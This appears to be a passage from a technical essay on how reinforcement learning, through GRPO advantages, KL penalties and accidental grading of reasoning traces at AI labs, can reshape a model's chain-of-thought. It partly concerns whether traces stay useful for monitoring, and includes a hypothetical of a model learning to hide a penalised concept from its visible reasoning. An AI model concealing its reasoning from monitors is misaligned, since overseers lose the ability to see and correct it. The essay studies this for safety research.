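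- A technical error exposed the trace to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- An earlier error in training Opus 4.6 did the same in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.
- Graders also had access to the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.

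Exposing the trace to a grader is not quite the same as training against the trace, as Redwood's title puts it. If the grader's input includes the trace but its score depends only on whether a file is correct, the trace doesn't affect the reward. If the grader is a language model that prefers clear and polite text, it may reward those qualities in the trace without anyone intending it. Redwood Research suggests testing this directly by altering only the trace and seeing whether the reward changes.

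Redwood also argues that a simple audit would have caught the larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, checking 100 at random would almost certainly turn up at least one. This check would usually miss an error that affects fewer than one sample in 10,000, so a developer may mistakenly believe that no grader sees the trace.

One of Redwood's writers guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Claude models put less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's models do. He thinks spillover matters more, because Claude doesn't separate its thinking sharply from its output and sometimes reasons in the response. He also suspects that the traces Anthropic uses for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning contribute. Anthropic has not published the data that would test these explanations. The post adds that new models could inherit the effects if a developer fine-tunes them on traces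 from affected models.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI later disclosed an accident of its own. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the language models that graded transcripts had read the traces. OpenAI investigated and argued that this had not made the traces less useful for monitoring. Redwood, which discussed the evidence with OpenAI staff, mostly agrees.

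The documentation therefore shows that, at both companies, some rewards could depend on the trace in some models, whatever the policy was. Nobody has published a comparison of how those traces read with and without the error, like the one DeepSeek ran for its language reward.

Outsiders can't make the comparison because they no longer see the raw text. For Claude 4 models, Anthropic's API returns a summary of the thinking, so if Long used one of those models, the Spanish reasoning he saw may have been a summary. For Claude 5 and later models, the API omits the summary unless a developer requests it. Hiding the trace also removes DeepSeek's main reason for polishing it, since users who never read the reasoning won't mind whether it uses "I" or "we".

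## The theoretical argument: how a reward for answers changes the reasoning text

In the M-Thinker experiments, rewarding a model only for correct answers changed the language of its reasoning. The formulas behind GRPO explain how this can happen and help test Long's claim that training on responses carries over to traces.

### One advantage for every token

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes a method that compares outputs with one another. The model writes a group of outputs for the same question (16 in the training of DeepSeek-R1), and each output gets a reward *r*. Its advantage is:

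*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an output's tokens more probable where they occurred if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes that the advantage is the same for every token of an output. So even when the reward depends only on the answer, a stray Chinese word in the trace gets the same advantage as the answer itself.

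*DeepSeekMath* also describes an alternative, process supervision, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This would separate good steps from bad ones, but it requires grading the trace, which Mowshowitz's rule forbids.

The original version of GRPO divides each output's total weight in the training update by its length. With the same advantage, a token in a 4,000-token trace gets a quarter of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token trace, so odd wording in long wrong traces is only weakly discouraged. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries now give all tokens in a group equal weight.

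### An example with four outputs

Suppose a model answers an English question four times. Two traces are in English, and one of them leads to a wrong answer. The other two mix English and Chinese, and both lead to the right answer. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

We can now add a language reward like DeepSeek's, which is 1 for a trace entirely in English and 0.8 for one with a fifth of its words in Chinese. The table shows the advantages in both cases. The last column shows the advantages when the two rewards are combined differently.

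| Output | Accuracy only | Accuracy plus language | Accuracy and language normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, correct | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.58 |
| English, wrong | −1.73 | −1.69 | −0.73 |
| Mixed, correct | 0.58 | 0.39 | −0.42 |
| Mixed, correct | 0.58 | 0.39 | −0.42 |

When only accuracy is rewarded, the advantages of the two mixed outputs add up to 1.15 and those of the two English outputs to −1.15, so mixing becomes more likely even though nobody rewarded it. Adding the language reward reduces these totals to 0.78 and −0.78, so mixing still becomes more likely, but more slowly. Mixing would become less likely in this group only if more than half of the words in the mixed traces were Chinese.

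If all four answers are correct, their accuracy rewards are equal, so accuracy alone would give every answer an advantage of zero. With the language reward added, the advantages depend only on language and are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The size of the language gap makes no difference here, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales it. Four stray words in a thousand would produce the same −1 as two hundred. A language reward therefore has the most influence on questions the model already answers reliably, and the least where accuracy varies.

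*GDPO* (2026) criticises GRPO for normalising the sum of the rewards, because different combinations can then receive the same advantage. If correctness and language are each worth 1, a correct answer in the wrong language gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right one. GDPO normalises each reward separately, adds the results and rescales the totals across the whole batch. The last column of the table shows the values before that rescaling, which would not change their signs. Under GDPO, correct mixed outputs have a negative advantage, so training would discourage them. Even a full list of a developer's rewards may therefore not reveal which way training pushed the language, because that also depends on how the rewards were normalised.

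### Usefulness, coincidence and drift

The example doesn't show that mixing languages helps. The only wrong answer may have been in English by chance, and the next group's wrong answer may be in a mixed trace. If the language has no effect on accuracy, the updates for and against mixing cancel out on average. Leaving aside the division by length, a word's probability rises on average only if writing it at that point makes a correct answer more likely.

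Training doesn't consistently favour a feature of the reasoning text just because it correlates with correct answers. Suppose a model has solved a problem in Chinese and is about to write a heading above its answer, in either English or Chinese. Traces that get this far are right more often than traces that get stuck, so the English heading is more common in correct outputs than in incorrect ones. But the answer will be the same under either heading, so the reward doesn't consistently favour the English one.

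This weakens Li and colleagues' explanation that mixing spread in the Tina-Open-RS1 run because mixed outputs scored higher. Higher scores would spread mixing consistently only if the switches themselves caused some of the difference in scores, and we can't tell from the scores whether they did. Once every output in a group mixes languages, the advantages can no longer favour or penalise mixing itself, because the group has no unmixed output for comparison.

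Chance can have a large effect in a single update. If one output in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong output's is −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces every quirk of wording in the correct trace. Later groups will make the same quirk more or less likely, but the reward has no tendency to return the wording to where it started, so drift can remove one of two equally good wordings. RLVR therefore does put pressure on the chain-of-thought, contrary to *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, but the pressure has no consistent direction for wording that doesn't affect the answer.

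When one language works better, models consistently shift toward it, and the shift can reinforce itself. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a retitled version of *Cross-lingual Collapse*, describes this process in small models learning mathematics in languages other than English. A model occasionally reasons in English, succeeds more often than it does in the language of the question, and so becomes more likely to use English again. In one run, a Llama model with three billion parameters trained on school mathematics in Ukrainian. Most of the switch to English came between steps 100 and 250. By the end, only 0.3% of the model's words were Ukrainian, and its accuracy had risen by 17 points to 70.9%. A language reward almost completely prevented the switch, but led to what the paper calls a modest drop in performance.

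Problem difficulty also mattered. A small Qwen model trained on easy problems in Korean still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps. When the researchers added harder problems, the figure fell to 14.5%. They think harder problems widen the gap between what the model can do in English and in Korean.

The choice of model also mattered, but less predictably. In Ukrainian, Llama switched to English and Qwen didn't, while in Thai, Qwen switched and Llama mostly didn't. The two models may have different strengths, but the outcome of a self-reinforcing process can also depend on a few early successes. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of the difference was due to luck.

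Earlier training limits what a reward can select, because a reward can't reinforce a language that the model never uses. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with GRPO and gave a bonus for the reasoning language. They rewarded reasoning in a language other than English only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces used that language. With their groups of eight outputs, a language at that threshold would appear in about 18% of groups.

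### The penalty for leaving the reference model

GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is a coefficient, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' token probabilities differ. Leaving aside a limit on the size of each update, the formula in *DeepSeekMath* implies that each token gets a push proportional to:

*A* + β(*p*_ref / *p* − 1)

Here *p* is the token's probability under the current model, and *p*_ref is its probability under the reference model. The penalty pushes up the probability of tokens that have become less likely than they were under the reference model, and pushes down the probability of those that have become more likely. It applies to the trace as well as the response, so it puts direct pressure on the trace's wording even when no reward scores the trace. If every answer in a group is correct and there is no other reward, *A* is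 zero and the penalty acts alone.

The strength of the penalty depends on β, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives as 0.001. At that value, an inherited word has to become about 1,000 times rarer before the penalty pushes its probability up as hard as an advantage of 1 would. The model in *DeepSeekMath* had a β of 0.04, so the word would have to become about 26 times rarer.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the point at which such training would ideally end. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the same result for RLVR, with β written out:

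*p*(output) ∝ *p*_ref(output) × exp(*r* / β)

The trained model's probability for an output is proportional to the reference model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Two outputs with the same reward get the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. If the reference model wrote a correct solution in Chinese nine times as often as a correct one in mixed languages, the trained model would too. The penalty therefore preserves the reference model's habits among correct solutions, while wrong answers almost disappear.

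Even at this ideal end point, mixing can become more common. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs to one question are mixed, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the others. Out of 100 outputs, 8 mixed ones and 45 others are correct, so removing the wrong answers raises the mixed share from 10% to about 15%.

The same calculation gives a rough benchmark for the Tina-Open-RS1 run. If we treat Li and colleagues' scores as shares of correct answers, removing the wrong outputs would have raised mixing from 25% to about 34%. Mixing rose to 100%, so the removal of wrong answers was probably not the only cause. Training doesn't adjust each output separately, so increasing mixing on one problem can also increase it on others, and chance can add to this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* also cautions that GRPO only approximates the objective behind the ideal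 result.

DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which further weakened the original model's influence. Guo and colleagues say this balances exploration against stability. Any drift over those 400 steps becomes part of the new reference, so the penalty then discourages moving away from it. R1-Zero's training was long enough for about 25 replacements.

Experiments suggest that such a small penalty preserves little. In Zhao and colleagues' small models, a single format took over at a coefficient of 0.001, the same value DeepSeek used, and removing the penalty gave similar performance. Dobler and colleagues used no penalty. Inherited habits can survive without one, as long as the reward doesn't select against them.

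### Long's argument about shared weights

So far, the reward has affected the trace because GRPO applies it to the whole output. Long's spillover argument relies instead on the trace and the response sharing weights. He claims that training on normal outputs automatically applies the same pressure to the reasoning.

In his example, a penalty covers the number 5, similar emoji and vague references to five things. He predicts that, under enough pressure, the model would learn to use the idea of 5 internally without writing it in the trace or the response. According to his footnote, researchers later confirmed the basic prediction that penalising a phrase in normal output also keeps it out of the trace.

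Shared weights make this kind of spillover possible, but they don't guarantee equal pressure. After a small update on one response token, the log-probability of a trace token changes by roughly:

η × *A* × (*g*_response · *g*_trace)

Here η is the size of the training step, and each *g* is a gradient, the direction of weight change that raises that token's probability fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the trace changes along with the response. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the trace hardly changes. If the product is negative, the trace changes in the opposite direction.

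A model generates each token from the text before it. When it writes the answer, that text includes the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model can learn to write differently in the reasoning and the answer. Claude Mythos 5 did this when it wrote rows of emoji in its reasoning and returned to ordinary prose before answering.

Dobler and colleagues measured a related carry-over, from one set of questions to another. They trained some models on questions in a single language, with a bonus for reasoning in that language. On questions in the same language, 94.9% of these models' traces used it. On questions in languages absent from training, 51.0% of traces used the training language, 35.0% used the language of the question and 9.0% used English. Nobody had rewarded these models for reasoning in German about a Korean question, for instance, so in about half of the traces, training affected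 reasoning about questions it had not covered.

The result was partly due to ambiguous training. A model that sees only German questions earns the same bonus whether it learns to reason in German or in the language of the question. Models trained on questions in all eleven languages consistently matched the question's language, even for languages they had not trained on. Spillover from responses to traces may also depend on how ambiguous the training is. A penalty on responses alone doesn't establish whether the rule also covers the trace, while training that allows 5 in one and penalises it in the other would teach the model to treat them differently.

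### Two routes from response to trace

Long's test with the number 5 can't isolate the effect of shared weights if the training uses GRPO. If one of four correct outputs loses its reward because its response contains a 5, that output's advantage is −1.73, and GRPO applies this advantage to the trace tokens as well as the response tokens. If writing 5 in the trace makes a 5 in the response more likely, training will make 5 less common in traces, even if a separate network writes the response. To isolate shared weights, researchers would have to apply the penalty only to the response tokens and leave the trace tokens out of the update. If 5 still disappeared from the traces, shared weights would be responsible.

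The same distinction applies to DeepSeek's helpfulness reward, which scored only the final summary. The grader wasn't given the trace, so it couldn't reward polite or tidy reasoning for its own sake. But GRPO, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, assigns one advantage to the whole output, so a high score for the summary would still have reinforced the trace that came before it.

Long proposes using separate models, an inner one that reasons and an outer one that talks to the user, and training only on whether the outer model's answer is correct. He lists several drawbacks. When an answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which model caused the error. The system has to switch models at the start and end of every trace. Developers would also have to avoid training the outer model to report misbehaviour by the inner one, and training it not to mention that misbehaviour could cause other problems.

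Separate weights would remove one of the two routes. But to become better at reasoning, the inner model has to learn from rewards for the outer model's answers, and this training would still make reasoning that tends to produce a penalised response less common. The proposal could at most reduce the pressure, and Long claims only that it should do so.

### Obedience learned earlier

Long also uses shared weights to explain why Claude obeyed his instructions about how to think. He takes Qwen3-4B's partial compliance as further evidence of pressure on the trace. This is the weakest step in his argument, because without new pressure a model keeps its existing habits, including following instructions in the prompt.

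Developers usually teach models to follow instructions before RLVR begins. Mathematics problems seldom include instructions about how to think, so a model rarely gains or loses reward by following them. The habit of following instructions could therefore survive RLVR without later training to support it. R1's IF-Eval score hardly changed during the first round of reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this explanation. But IF-Eval doesn't test instructions about the reasoning trace, so this evidence is only indirect.

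This explanation still needs some carry-over, because a model that learned to follow instructions mainly in responses would have to apply that learning to the trace. Shared weights make this possible. The disagreement with Long is about whether later training has to keep reinforcing the behavior. If models learned it earlier, they should already obey instructions about the trace before RLVR, and further training on responses should make little difference. If Long is right, compliance should rise as that training continues. Ettinger and colleagues released versions of Olmo 3 from every stage, so researchers could run the ReasonIF instructions on each version before and after RLVR. They could then train the last version further on responses alone, leaving the trace tokens out of the update.

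The gap between traces and responses in ReasonIF suggests that any carry-over from responses to traces is partial. Fine-tuning on traces that begin with "Okay" directly makes that word more likely, while training on responses can affect it only through what the two kinds of text share. This difference would explain why instructions so rarely displaced "Okay" in Van Deventer and colleagues' experiments.

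Qwen3.5-27B reasons in Spanish when told to and Qwen3-32B doesn't. This difference likely comes from what each model learned in training, including any examples or rewards that applied to the trace itself. Shared weights can't explain it, since each model uses one network to write both its traces and its responses.
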